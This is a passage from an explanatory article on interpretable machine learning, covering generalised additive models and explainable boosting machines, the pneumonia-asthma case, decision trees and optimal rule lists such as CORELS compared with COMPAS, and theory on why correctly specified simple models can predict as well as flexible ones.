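3. Smooth what remains against the chosen feature. The result, centred at zero, becomes that feature's new curve.
4. Move on to the next feature, and keep cycling through them until the fit stops improving.

For a yes-or-no outcome, backfitting runs inside the iteratively reweighted procedure used for GLMs. Each round computes the working outcomes and row weights as for a GLM, then fits a weighted additive model instead of a weighted linear regression.

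They tried this on 306 patients who had had surgery for breast cancer. The outcome was survival for at least five years, and the features were age, year of operation and the number of lymph nodes with signs of cancer. Other statisticians had already built a GLM for the same data by hand, with a cubic curve for age, the logarithm of the node count and a product of age and year.

| Model | Degrees of freedom | Deviance |
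|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | 1 | 353.7 |
| A straight line for each feature | 4 | 328.8 |
| GAM with automatic smoothing | 8.0 | 308.2 |
| GLM built by hand | 7 | 302.3 |

Hastie and Tibshirani advertised their method as needing no "detective work" from the statistician. The GAM recovered most of the improvement over straight lines, and its curves looked much like those in the hand-built model. But the hand-built model fitted slightly better with fewer degrees of freedom, and it was the only one with an interaction. All four deviances come from the patients used for fitting, so they don't show which model would predict best for new patients.

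Current software generally estimates all the curves together by maximising the penalised likelihood, and estimates the smoothing parameters in the same fit. Wood recounts that the first practical methods for several smoothing parameters, in the early 1990s, took time proportional to the cube of the number of rows, so doubling the data made them take eight times as long. Splines with a limited number of basis functions made the time roughly proportional to the number of rows. Wood's package mgcv, for the statistical language R, uses this approach, and Doohan, Kook and Burke credit it with substantially advancing the theory and practice of GAMs in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2026).

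### Building curves out of small trees

A shape function doesn't have to be smooth. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke compared splines with step functions made from small decision trees, and the best tree-based versions had about 5% less error on average. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) introduced in *InterpretML*, a paper about Microsoft's open-source package of that name, builds on this result. It uses gradient boosting, which adds many small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. In an ordinary boosted model, a tree can use any combination of features. In the first stage of an EBM, each tree may use only one:

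1. Divide the range of each feature into bins and set every shape function to zero.
2. Take the first feature and fit a small tree that predicts the current errors from that feature alone.
3. Multiply the tree's output by a low learning rate, such as 0.01, and add it to the feature's shape function.
4. Recompute the errors and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next feature. After the last feature, return to the first, and continue for hundreds or thousands of rounds.
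5. Repeat the whole procedure on different random selections of the training rows and average the resulting shape functions. This is bagging, and the spread between the repetitions provides error bars.
6. Store each averaged shape function as a lookup table with one contribution per bin.

The last step is possible because a sum of functions of one feature is itself a function of that feature. Suppose one tree adds 0.05 for debt above 40% and subtracts 0.05 otherwise, and another adds 0.03 for debt above 50% and subtracts 0.01 otherwise. Together they make a table with three rows: −0.06 up to 40%, +0.04 from 40% to 50% and +0.08 above that. Thousands more trees on debt would change the numbers and add rows, but there would still be one table. A tree that tested both debt and late payments would not fit into it. Because each tree tests only one feature, an EBM can contain as many trees as a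 black-box ensemble and still be a white box. To make a prediction, the software looks up one value per feature, adds them and converts the sum with the link function. Nori and colleagues found EBMs somewhat slower to train than similar methods but among the fastest at prediction.

Because the learning rate is low, the order in which the features are fitted doesn't matter. Debt and monthly repayments, for example, are highly correlated. At a learning rate of 1, the first tree on debt could remove nearly all of the error that the two features can explain, leaving almost nothing for repayments. At a rate of 0.01, it removes about 1% of that error, and the first tree on repayments is then fitted to the remaining 99%. Over many rounds the two features share the effect almost equally, although the data alone don't determine whether this division is right.

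### Adding a few pairs of features

A purely additive model cannot express, for instance, that late payments matter more for people with heavy debt. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, added terms for selected pairs of features and called the result a GA2M:

$$g(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid x]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j) \in S} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

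Here $S$ is the set of chosen pairs. A person can read a pair term as a heat map, a grid with one feature on each axis and colours showing the contributions. Heat maps of three features are much harder to draw, so the model has no terms with more than two features.

Fifty features form 1,225 pairs, which is too many to read and often too many to fit carefully. The method therefore fits the single-feature curves first, holds them fixed and searches the remaining errors for signs of interaction. Its ranking procedure, FAST, cuts each of the two features once, which divides the cases into four groups, and uses the average error in each group as the prediction for that group. It tries every combination of cuts and scores the pair by the combination that reduces the squared error most.

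Suppose the lender has 100 borrowers, with 25 in each group. The average remaining error is +0.1 for those with low debt and few late payments, +0.1 for those with high debt and many late payments, and −0.1 for the other two groups. Neither feature alone predicts these errors, because the averages cancel. Using the four group averages to predict them lowers the total squared error by $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$, and this reduction measures the evidence for an interaction between the two features. Running totals over the bins let FAST evaluate each combination of cuts with very little computation, so it can check all pairs quickly. The software then uses boosting again to fit full pair terms for only the highest-ranked pairs.

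On an artificial problem with ten features, 10,000 rows and eleven true interactions, FAST ranked ten of the eleven above every false pair in less than a second. Two older methods found all eleven, but one took almost a week. FAST is less reliable when there are many features. With 100 features, which form 4,950 pairs, it needed about a million rows to rank the pairs fairly accurately. Correlated features can also produce false interactions. In Lou and colleagues' test, the weight of one such pair shrank quickly as boosting continued, so a false pair that gets into the model may end up with little influence.

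Spline GAMs can also include interactions, by letting the coefficients of one feature's curve vary smoothly with another feature. Wood shows a logistic model of retinopathy, an eye disease, among people with diabetes. The model has curves for disease duration, body mass index and a measure of blood sugar, plus an interaction term for each pair. The estimated penalties removed two of the interaction terms and made the blood-sugar curve nearly straight. The analyst still has to specify the candidate pairs, and Doohan and colleagues observe that users of spline GAMs often leave out complex interactions because these are difficult to estimate.

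As in a GLM, an interaction changes what the single-feature term means. Once the lender's model has a heat map for debt and late payments, the reader has to add the values from the heat map and the debt curve to find the effect of debt.

### Pneumonia risk and hospital readmission

The best-known application of these models began with a large project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another program in the project, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

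In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls asking the project's doctors about this rule, and they thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia, so hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often directly to intensive care. People with asthma may also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia. If a hospital had used a model with this pattern to decide whom to admit, it could have sent them home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

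The project team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, which the team knew how to correct. But they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. They used logistic regression instead. It had also given asthma a negative weight, but anyone could see that weight and change it.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to one of the project's datasets and fitted a GA2M to it. The dataset covered 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died, and had 46 features for each patient, drawn from medical histories, examinations, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. Cross-validation selected ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of features, which, added to the 46 single features, gave the model 56 terms.

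They also predicted which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The dataset for this task was far larger, with 195,901 patients for training, 100,823 for testing and 3,956 features. About 9% of the patients were readmitted.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
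| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The GA2M did at least as well as the black boxes on both tasks, but the differences for pneumonia are small. That test set contained only about 470 deaths, too few to separate models whose AUCs differ by a few thousandths. The logistic regression also had less detailed inputs, because medical experts on the original project had divided each continuous measurement into ranges, with ten for age. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which is most of its lead over logistic regression.

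The single-feature curves came from boosted trees and were quite detailed. Age contributed about −0.27 up to age 50, reached zero at around 70 and rose to +0.35 at 86. The curve had small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the second may be an artefact. A heat map for age and cancer showed that risk rose with age among patients without cancer but was highest for the youngest patients with cancer.

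Some curves showed more about the records than about the disease. For 91% of patients, the recorded heart rate was zero, which meant that staff hadn't measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the curve over that range was based on no data.

The asthma term was again negative. Since it is a separate term, an analyst can set it to zero, or use medical knowledge to redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Because each term is centred to average zero, removing one doesn't shift the average score. The GA2M also predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the original project hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early, aggressive care was again the cause, and recommended investigating before editing those terms.

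Caruana advises against deleting the asthma column before training, because other features correlated with asthma could then take over part of its effect, where nobody would think to look. He prefers to keep the column, read the fitted term and edit it. Whether the term needs editing depends on how the model will be used. An insurer that wants to forecast the costs of patients who will receive the usual care should leave the asthma term alone, because it is accurate for that purpose.

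An edited term is an expert judgement, not an estimate from the data. This is true whether experts set the asthma term to zero or to a positive value, because these records can't show how patients with asthma would fare if hospitals sent them home. The doctors' explanation of the pattern was also a judgement. The rules and the logistic regression had already revealed the asthma problem, but the GA2M made such patterns visible without giving up accuracy.

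The readmission model had 4,456 terms, too many to read, so Caruana and colleagues sorted them by their contribution to one patient's score. For a patient with a predicted readmission risk of 93%, the two largest were 40 inpatient visits in total (+0.31) and 19 in the past year (+0.30). For another patient at about the same risk, the top six terms were all drugs, mostly for cancer and the side effects of treating it. Together they added 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of readmission by about 4.7. These contributions are exact, but they reflect associations, so the drugs may only be a sign that a patient's cancer isn't responding to treatment.

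### GAMs in use in 2025 and 2026

Spline GAMs remain a standard statistical tool, and Wood published a new review of them in 2025. Some fields have been slow to adopt them. *Method* (2025), an introduction to GAMs for animal scientists, finds surprisingly little use of them in that field, even though its researchers have long studied curves such as milk yield over a lactation. It attributes this partly to a tradition of using other kinds of regression model.

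EBMs are available for Python through InterpretML, and Greenwell's package gives R users access to the same software. The algorithm has changed since 2019. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation, versions since February 2024 no longer rely on strict rotation by default. They add greedy steps, which favour the features that currently reduce the error most, and a smoothing stage. These changes can improve accuracy but also alter the graphs, so two analysts with the same data may see different curves if they use different versions. A setting restores the old behaviour.

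Neural additive models use a small neural network for each shape function. The calculations inside these networks are hard to follow, but each network takes only one feature, so a plot of its output over that feature's range shows everything the network contributes.

An EBM can easily grow too large to read as a whole, because it keeps at least one term for every feature, even useless ones that ordinary gradient boosting can leave out. Greenwell fitted an EBM with default settings to 85 features of insurance customers and got 85 curves and 77 pair terms. An analyst who wants a shorter model has to remove features and limit the number of pairs.

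## When is a decision tree readable, and when does it stop being so?

A decision tree can represent interactions without the extra term that a generalised additive model needs for each one, because each test applies only to the cases that earlier tests send to it. For example, a lender's tree might check late payments only for applicants whose debt exceeds 40% of their income. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that "trees rate an A+" on interpretability, and *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) quotes the remark as an example of a long-standing view. Breiman's rating is largely right for small trees, although even these can mislead a reader about which tests mattered.

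### Growing a tree and pruning it

Breiman and three colleagues published the classic method, CART (classification and regression trees), in 1984. It first grows a tree by splitting the data repeatedly, and then cuts the tree back:

1. Try every feature and every cut-off between neighbouring values, and measure how mixed the outcomes are in the two groups that each split produces.
2. Keep the split that leaves the groups least mixed.
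3. Repeat both steps inside each group until the tree reaches a set size.
4. Prune the tree by undoing splits that improve the predictions too little to justify the extra leaves.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual measure of mixing is Gini impurity, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of positive cases in the group. It is 0 when every case has the same outcome and 0.5 when the outcomes are evenly mixed.

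Suppose that 40 of 100 borrowers default, so the impurity is $2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. A split at 40% debt produces two groups of 50, with 35 defaults in the high-debt group and 5 in the low-debt group. Their impurities are 0.42 and 0.18, which average 0.30. A split on account age might produce two groups of 50 with 25 and 15 defaults, for an average impurity of 0.46. CART would choose the debt split, then look for the best split within each of the resulting groups.

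The finished tree divides the possible cases into regions $R_1, \dots, R_m$, one per leaf, and predicts a constant $c_i$ in each:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i \, \mathbf{1}[x \in R_i]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[x \in R_i]$ is 1 if the case falls in region $i$ and 0 otherwise, so only one term counts for any case. The constant is the average outcome of the training rows in that region. After the debt split, the lender's tree predicts a default risk of 0.7 above 40% debt and 0.1 below it.

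CART is greedy: it picks the best split at each step without considering later splits. Suppose another 100 borrowers fall evenly into four groups, by high or low debt and by fixed or variable interest. Everyone with high debt and variable interest defaults, as does everyone with low debt and fixed interest, and nobody else does. Splitting on either feature alone leaves the impurity at 0.5, but splitting on both reduces it to zero. This is one reason to grow a large tree and prune it afterwards, instead of stopping at the first unhelpful split. CART can still miss the pattern if an irrelevant feature happens to reduce the impurity slightly and so becomes the first split.

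### Reading the partition or reading the formula

A tree's formula is a sum, like a linear model's, but people read the two models differently. Räz argues that readers understand a linear model through its formula. One more unit of a feature has the same effect everywhere, so anyone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at every point. With a tree, readers can't infer the prediction for high-debt borrowers from the prediction for low-debt borrowers. They have to start from the whole partition, the way the tree divides up the cases, and work down to the value in each region.

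Räz looked for a mathematical property that could explain why both linear models and decision trees are interpretable. Linear functions are continuous and smooth, and they only rise or only fall as a feature increases. A tree's predictions jump at each cut-off and may rise and then fall. With continuous features, the only functions that both models can represent are constants, which give every case the same prediction. Räz concludes that no single mathematical property makes a model interpretable, and that linear models and trees are separate paradigms.

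The tree's partition is readable because CART builds it by repeated splitting, so each region can be described by a series of tests. An arbitrary set of rectangles could be hard to describe. The description works for any number of features, and the reader can ignore any feature that the tree doesn't test. A five-leaf tree is therefore as easy to read with 500 columns of data as with five.

Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) add up terms, as a linear model does, but each term is zero over part of a feature's range, which divides up the cases as a tree does. Räz points out that the method's measure of complexity counts both variables and splits. Analysts have no theoretical rule for weighing one against the other, so the two kinds of simplicity remain distinct even in MARS.

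### Overfitting, instability and smooth relations

If CART never stops splitting, it overfits. The tree can fit any finite dataset perfectly, however complicated the underlying function, as long as cases with the same inputs always have the same outcome. Räz infers from this that only small trees are interpretable.

Small trees can also change a lot when the data change a little. Suppose the lender's 100 borrowers could also be split by late payments, into two groups of 50, with 34 and 6 defaults. The average impurity would be 0.32, so CART would still choose the debt split, at 0.30. Now replace one defaulter who had high debt and few late payments with one who has low debt and many late payments. The average impurity is now 0.314 for the debt split and 0.309 for the late-payment split, so CART puts late payments at the top of the tree. Every later split then works on different groups and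 may change too. Räz classes this instability, like the fragility of linear weights, as a problem of understanding the world with the model, so the tree's first test is not necessarily a discovery about borrowers. Averaging many trees reduces the instability, but the result is a random forest, which is a black box.

A tree represents smooth relations awkwardly because its prediction is constant within each region. Suppose an outcome equals one feature that runs from 0 to 1. To keep every prediction within 0.05 of the truth, a tree needs ten leaves, each covering a tenth of the range. If the outcome is the sum of two such features, it needs at least 400 leaves, and with three features at least 27,000. A linear model represents the last case exactly with three weights and an intercept. The number of leaves grows so quickly because the tree has to fit the effect of each feature again within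 every range of the others. If late payments have the same effect at every level of debt, a tree is a poor way to show it.

### Redundant tests and equivalent trees

To explain one prediction of a tree, people usually list the tests on the path from the top to the relevant leaf. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, showed that such a list often contains tests that make no difference. One of their examples is a textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read a message:

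- If the message is long, predict that they skip it.
- If it is short and starts a new thread, predict that they read it.
- If it is a short follow-up, predict that they read it only if they know the author.

The path for a short follow-up from a known author has three conditions, but the follow-up condition is redundant because a short message from a known author gets the same prediction in a new thread. If a lender's tree had this structure, a refused applicant who read the path might blame a fact that had no bearing on the refusal.

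Izza and colleagues proved that, for some functions, even the smallest possible decision tree has paths with more conditions than necessary. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. Any tree that represents this rule exactly has to check the signs one after another, so the path for someone with only the last sign contains ten conditions (nine signs absent and one present), although the last condition alone is enough for a refusal. With $m$ signs, this path is $m$ times as long as it needs to be.

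They also measured redundancy in trees trained with a commercial tool, Interpretable AI, with at most six tests on any path. The results varied widely between datasets:

| Dataset | Paths in the tree | Paths with a redundant condition | Average share of conditions that are redundant in those paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 22 | 86% | 45% |
| Lending | 23 | 73% | 25% |
| Adult | 42 | 33% | 25% |
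| COMPAS | 39 | 17% | 17% |
| Pendigits | 61 | 0% | none |

In previously published optimal sparse trees designed to be interpretable, between 55% and 75% of paths contained redundant conditions. One path in a tic-tac-toe tree had five conditions, but only two were needed for the prediction.

Software can remove the redundant conditions from a path. It drops one condition at a time and puts it back if a case that meets the remaining conditions could reach a different prediction. In tests by Izza and colleagues, this took less than a tenth of a second per prediction. The shortened explanation is exact, unlike most post-hoc explanations of black boxes. Izza and colleagues conclude that trees do not deserve to be called interpretable if the word means giving succinct explanations. The conclusion depends on that definition, because a redundant path is still a true and sufficient account of the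 prediction, and anyone can follow it by hand. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), a review, nevertheless treats the interpretability of trees as a misconception because paths can be redundant.

The order of the tests can be misleading too. If a lender refuses only applicants with both high debt and several late payments, a tree can test either feature first and make the same predictions. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) calls such trees predictively equivalent. The choice between them is arbitrary, but it matters when information is missing. If an applicant has no late payments and their debt is unknown, a tree that starts with debt cannot get past its first test, while one that starts with late payments approves them. Common measures of a feature's importance also change with the order.

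McTavish and colleagues counted the trees that scored almost as well as the best one on several datasets. For the COMPAS data they found about 12,800, but only about 2,100 of these made different predictions. They propose rewriting each tree as a minimal list of sufficient conditions, such as "high debt and several late payments", so that trees that always make the same predictions get the same list. This is fast for small trees but can be slow for large ones. The modeller would still have to choose among the roughly 2,100 COMPAS models that make different predictions but have nearly equal scores.

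### Searching for the best small tree

CART gives no indication of how far its tree is from the best one of its size. Researchers who want a guarantee state what they mean by "best" as an objective to minimise:

$$\min_{f} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq y_i] + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

The first term is the share of training rows the model gets wrong. The size is the number of leaves in a tree, or of rules in a rule list, which is a series of "if, else if" statements. With $\lambda = 0.01$, another leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the rows. In the lender's example, a tree with no splits predicts that nobody will default and scores 0.40 + 0.01 = 0.41. With the debt split, the tree makes 20 errors and has two leaves, so it scores 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22.

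Finding the optimal tree is NP-hard, as is selecting the best features for a linear model, and the search methods are related. GOSDT, introduced in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020), calculates a lower limit on the score of every tree that could grow from a partly built one. It counts the errors in the finished leaves, which it will not split further, and assumes the rest of the tree will make none. Suppose a partly built tree has three leaves, and the only finished one misclassifies 20 of the 100 borrowers. Whatever happens to the other two leaves, the score will be at least 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23. That is worse than 0.22, so GOSDT discards this tree and everything that could grow from it.

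GOSDT also identifies each subproblem by the rows it contains, so it finds the best subtree for a group of rows once and reuses it. For example, testing debt and then late payments can isolate the same borrowers as testing late payments and then debt. Some earlier programs saved time by never placing a cut-off between neighbouring cases with the same outcome. Lin and colleagues built a dataset on which this shortcut lowers the best achievable training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

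Optimal methods can make trees much easier to read. On one standard test problem, GOSDT's tree has nine leaves, compared with 16 for CART's, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2021). In 2021, optimal methods could handle thousands of rows and tens of yes-or-no features within about ten minutes. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) presents a faster version of GOSDT that uses a boosted-tree model to guide the search.

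CORELS, from Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, does the same for rule lists. Every rule list is also a decision tree, but there are fewer lists than trees of the same depth, which makes the search easier. Even so, 122 candidate conditions can form about 25 billion different lists of five rules. Besides a lower limit like GOSDT's, CORELS uses several facts about optimal lists to reduce this number:

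- Each rule must apply to at least a share $\lambda$ of the rows, since otherwise deleting it would improve the score.
- If several partial lists contain the same conditions in different orders, only the best order needs further work.
- If some rows have identical features but different outcomes, every model must get some of them wrong, which raises the lower limit.

Finding the best list usually takes much less time than proving it is the best. On records of 29,595 police stops in New York, with $\lambda = 0.01$, CORELS found the optimal list in about 0.01 seconds and took 70 seconds to prove it optimal. With $\lambda = 0.0025$, which allows longer lists, the times were 56 seconds and 27 minutes. The proof applies only to the training data, the candidate conditions and the chosen $\lambda$.

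### Three rules compared with COMPAS

The best-known CORELS model predicts whether someone will face a new criminal charge within two years:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if they are 21 to 23 and have two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if they have more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

Angelino and colleagues compared such lists with COMPAS, the proprietary tool that American courts use. They used ProPublica's published records of people who received a COMPAS score before trial in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Removing incomplete records left 6,907 people, 46% of whom faced a new charge. They trained CORELS on nine tenths of the data, tested it on the remaining tenth and repeated this ten times. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and they counted 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge,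 as ProPublica had done.

The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. Results varied by almost two percentage points between test sets, so the half-point difference doesn't show that either is more accurate. Random forests and the other methods in the comparison did no better. All of them improved only modestly on predicting "no" for everyone, which would have been right 54% of the time. Even a list of two rules based on age and prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues note that Dressel and Farid later got a similar result with a logistic regression on the same two features.

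The comparison gave CORELS some advantages. It was trained on data about people from the same county as the test cases, whereas, according to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without fitting it by any standard machine-learning method. Reducing COMPAS's ten risk levels to yes or no also discarded any information in the difference between a 5 and a 10. The result is good evidence that a secret model with more than 130 inputs was unnecessary for this yes-or-no prediction in Broward County. It is weaker evidence about how well the two models rank people by risk, or about other places.

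The same records are at the centre of a dispute over whether COMPAS is racially biased. ProPublica's accusation, which criminologists disputed, rested both on its linear model and on COMPAS's errors. COMPAS wrongly predicted new charges more often for black defendants, and wrongly predicted none more often for white defendants. The rule lists had almost the same pattern of errors, although they used only age, sex and prior offences. When Angelino and colleagues made race available as a feature, none of the optimal lists used it. They suggest that the pattern may come from differences in the data, in which black defendants were younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. A model that doesn't use race can therefore produce such error rates, but this doesn't show that either model is fair. Angelino and colleagues don't claim that their lists are fair,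 only that a transparent model makes fairness easier to debate.

The list is also easier to read than it looks, because the first three rules all predict yes. Their order doesn't matter, despite the "otherwise" clauses, and a person who meets any one of them gets that prediction. The exact cut-offs are less reliable, because they shifted with the training data. In seven of the ten repetitions the second rule covered ages 21 to 22, and in the other three CORELS added a rule for ages 23 to 25.

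Short lists also lead to fewer errors, because clerks make mistakes when they enter answers. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of those that ask only for age, sex and prior offences.

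## Why can a correctly specified simple model predict as well as a flexible one?

A model is correctly specified if its assumed form contains the true relation between the features and the expected outcome. A simple model of the right form has few parameters to estimate, and extra flexibility can do little to improve its predictions. The mathematics behind this is well established, but it is much less certain that a suitable simple form usually exists or that analysts can find it.

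### Approximation error and estimation error

Suppose the lender wants to predict how much money each loan will lose. Even someone who knew the true relation between the features and the expected loss would make errors, because borrowers with identical features have different luck. No model can remove that noise. Any error beyond it has two sources:

$$\underbrace{R(\hat f) - R(f_0)}_{\text{excess error}} = \underbrace{R(f^*) - R(f_0)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat f) - R(f^*)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

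Here $R(f)$ is the expected squared error of $f$ on new cases, $f_0$ is the true relation, $f^*$ is the best function the model's form can express, and $\hat f$ is the function fitted to the data. Approximation error comes from a wrong form, such as a straight line for a curved relation, and more data won't reduce it. Estimation error comes from having finite data and shrinks as the number of rows grows.

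A correctly specified model has no approximation error. A very flexible model may have almost none, whatever the true relation is, but it usually has more estimation error. The average of $n$ outcomes with noise variance $\sigma^2$ has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$, and each coefficient in a linear regression adds roughly that amount. The estimation error of a linear model with $p$ coefficients is therefore about $\sigma^2 p/n$.

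*Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) proves that ordinary least squares has the lowest possible worst-case error when the linear form is correct and the coefficients could have any values. A method that allows more shapes therefore cannot guarantee a lower error, although one that uses extra information, such as a hint that most coefficients are near zero, can do better.

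### How many rows a flexible method needs

A nonparametric model has no form fixed in advance, and its complexity can grow with the data. The simplest kind predicts an applicant's outcome by averaging the outcomes of similar borrowers. Suppose each of $d$ features runs from 0 to 1, and the average covers a neighbourhood of width $h$ in every feature. If the true function is twice-smooth, meaning roughly that its slope changes gradually, the average is off by about $h^2$ because the neighbours differ from the applicant, which adds about $h^4$ to the squared error. With $n$ borrowers in the data, the neighbourhood holds about $nh^d$ of them, so noise adds about $1/(nh^d)$.

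A wider neighbourhood increases the first error and reduces the second. The best compromise makes them about equal, at $h = n^{-1/(4+d)}$, and gives a squared error of about

$$n^{-4/(4+d)}$$

With ten features and 10,000 rows, the best width is 0.52, so each neighbourhood spans about half the range of every feature but holds only about 14 borrowers. Stone (1982) proved in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* that no method can improve on this rate for twice-smooth functions in general.

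An additive model avoids most of this problem. Stone (1985), in *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models*, showed that spline estimates of each shape function converge at the single-feature rate, $n^{-4/5}$, regardless of the number of features. The table sets all constants, including the noise variance, to one.

| Assumed form | Estimation error | With 10 features and 10,000 rows | Rows needed to halve the error |
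|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 coefficients | $p/n$ | 0.001 | 2 times as many |
| Additive, 10 smooth curves | $d \times n^{-4/5}$ | 0.006 | 2.4 times as many |
| Any smooth function | $n^{-4/(4+d)}$ | 0.07 | 11 times as many |

The general method would need about 50 million rows to match the additive model's error with 10,000.

Interactions add more estimation error than single curves, but far less than full generality does. According to *On the rate of convergence of a neural network regression estimate* (2019), Stone later proved that a sum of functions of at most $d^*$ features each can be estimated at the rate for $d^*$ features. For pairs, that rate is $n^{-2/3}$, or about 0.002 per pair at 10,000 rows. A GA2M with ten curves and five pair terms would have an estimation error of about 0.017, a quarter of the general method's.

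Irrelevant features also add little error. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2010), in *Minimax-optimal rates for sparse additive models over kernel classes via convex programming*, studied additive models in which only $s$ of $d$ candidate features matter and nobody knows which. For smooth curves, independent features and $n$ rows, the error is about $s \times n^{-4/5}$ for estimating the curves plus $s \ln d / n$ for finding the relevant features. With five relevant features among 50 and 10,000 rows, the two terms are about 0.003 and 0.002.

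### What the rates assume

The errors in the table are only illustrative because they use constants of one. Real constants depend on the noise, how sharply the true function bends and how the features are distributed. The constants don't affect the last column, because they cancel when the same method gets more rows.

The two smooth rates also hold only under certain conditions on the data. *Asymptotic equivalence for nonparametric additive regression* (Jirak, Meister and Rohde, 2026) states them for noise that is independent of the features and has constant variance, and for features that leave no part of their joint range nearly empty. Debt and monthly repayments would come close to violating the last condition, because one is almost never high when the other is low. The features in an additive model also can't be so closely related that their curves can't be estimated separately.

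The general rate describes the worst case among all smooth functions. If the true function is additive, a flexible method may do better than this rate even when that structure isn't specified in advance. *On the rate of convergence of a neural network regression estimate* cites several proofs that neural networks can do this when the true function has a suitable low-dimensional structure. The figure of 50 million rows is therefore not a forecast of how much data neural networks or boosted trees need.

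These proofs also don't show that a network will match a GAM on a dataset of ordinary size. *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds* (2021) quotes one such result, by Bauer and Kohler, in which the error bound is the low-dimensional rate multiplied by $(\ln n)^3$. At 10,000 rows that factor is about 780, so the bound is almost useless, although the network's actual error could be much lower.

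Noise also makes the differences between methods small relative to their total error. If the noise variance is one, the total squared errors in the table are about 1.001, 1.006 and 1.07. The general method has 72 times the estimation error of the linear model, but its total error is only 7% higher. When outcomes are noisy, a correctly specified simple model should therefore often predict about as well as a flexible one, and clearly better only when data are scarce.

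### When the form is wrong: exclusive-or

All of this depends on the model having the correct form, and a model with the wrong form can be useless. An example is the exclusive-or pattern, in which CART can fail to find a useful first split. There, 100 borrowers fall into four equal groups by debt and type of interest rate, and a borrower defaults if exactly one of the statements "debt is high" and "the rate is fixed" is true.

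| Debt | Interest rate | Defaults? | Best additive prediction | Prediction with a product term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | variable | yes | 0.5 | 1 |
| High | fixed | no | 0.5 | 0 |
| Low | variable | no | 0.5 | 0 |
| Low | fixed | yes | 0.5 | 1 |

No additive score can rank these borrowers better than chance. Suppose the score gives $a$ points for high debt and $b$ points for a variable rate. The two groups of defaulters score $a+b$ and 0, and the two groups of non-defaulters score $a$ and $b$. Subtracting each non-defaulter's score from each defaulter's gives $b$, $a$, $-a$ and $-b$. Every pair that the score ranks correctly has a matching pair that it ranks wrongly, so the AUC is exactly 0.5 for any choice of points, and adding more borrowers would not change it.

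One extra feature solves the problem. Code high debt and a variable rate as +1, and low debt and a fixed rate as −1. The probability of default is then

$$p = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \text{debt} \times \text{rate}$$

which is right for every borrower. The model is still a weighted sum that anyone can read, but someone or something had to include the product. A GA2M's ranking procedure would find this pair easily, because the four group averages remove all the remaining error. It would fail on the three-feature version, in which a borrower defaults if an odd number of three conditions hold, since no pair of features carries any information there.

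A decision tree with four leaves also represents exclusive-or exactly, although CART may not find it. An optimal search that minimises error plus a penalty of 0.01 per leaf would find it, because the four-leaf tree scores 0.04 and a tree with no splits scores 0.51. A model can therefore fail because its form is wrong, or because its form is right but the fitting procedure didn't find the right model of that form.

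Pure exclusive-or is an extreme case. Features that interact usually also have separate effects, so an additive model captures part of the pattern. But the example rules out any general theorem that simple models predict as well as flexible ones.

### Rudin's claim that no trade-off is necessary

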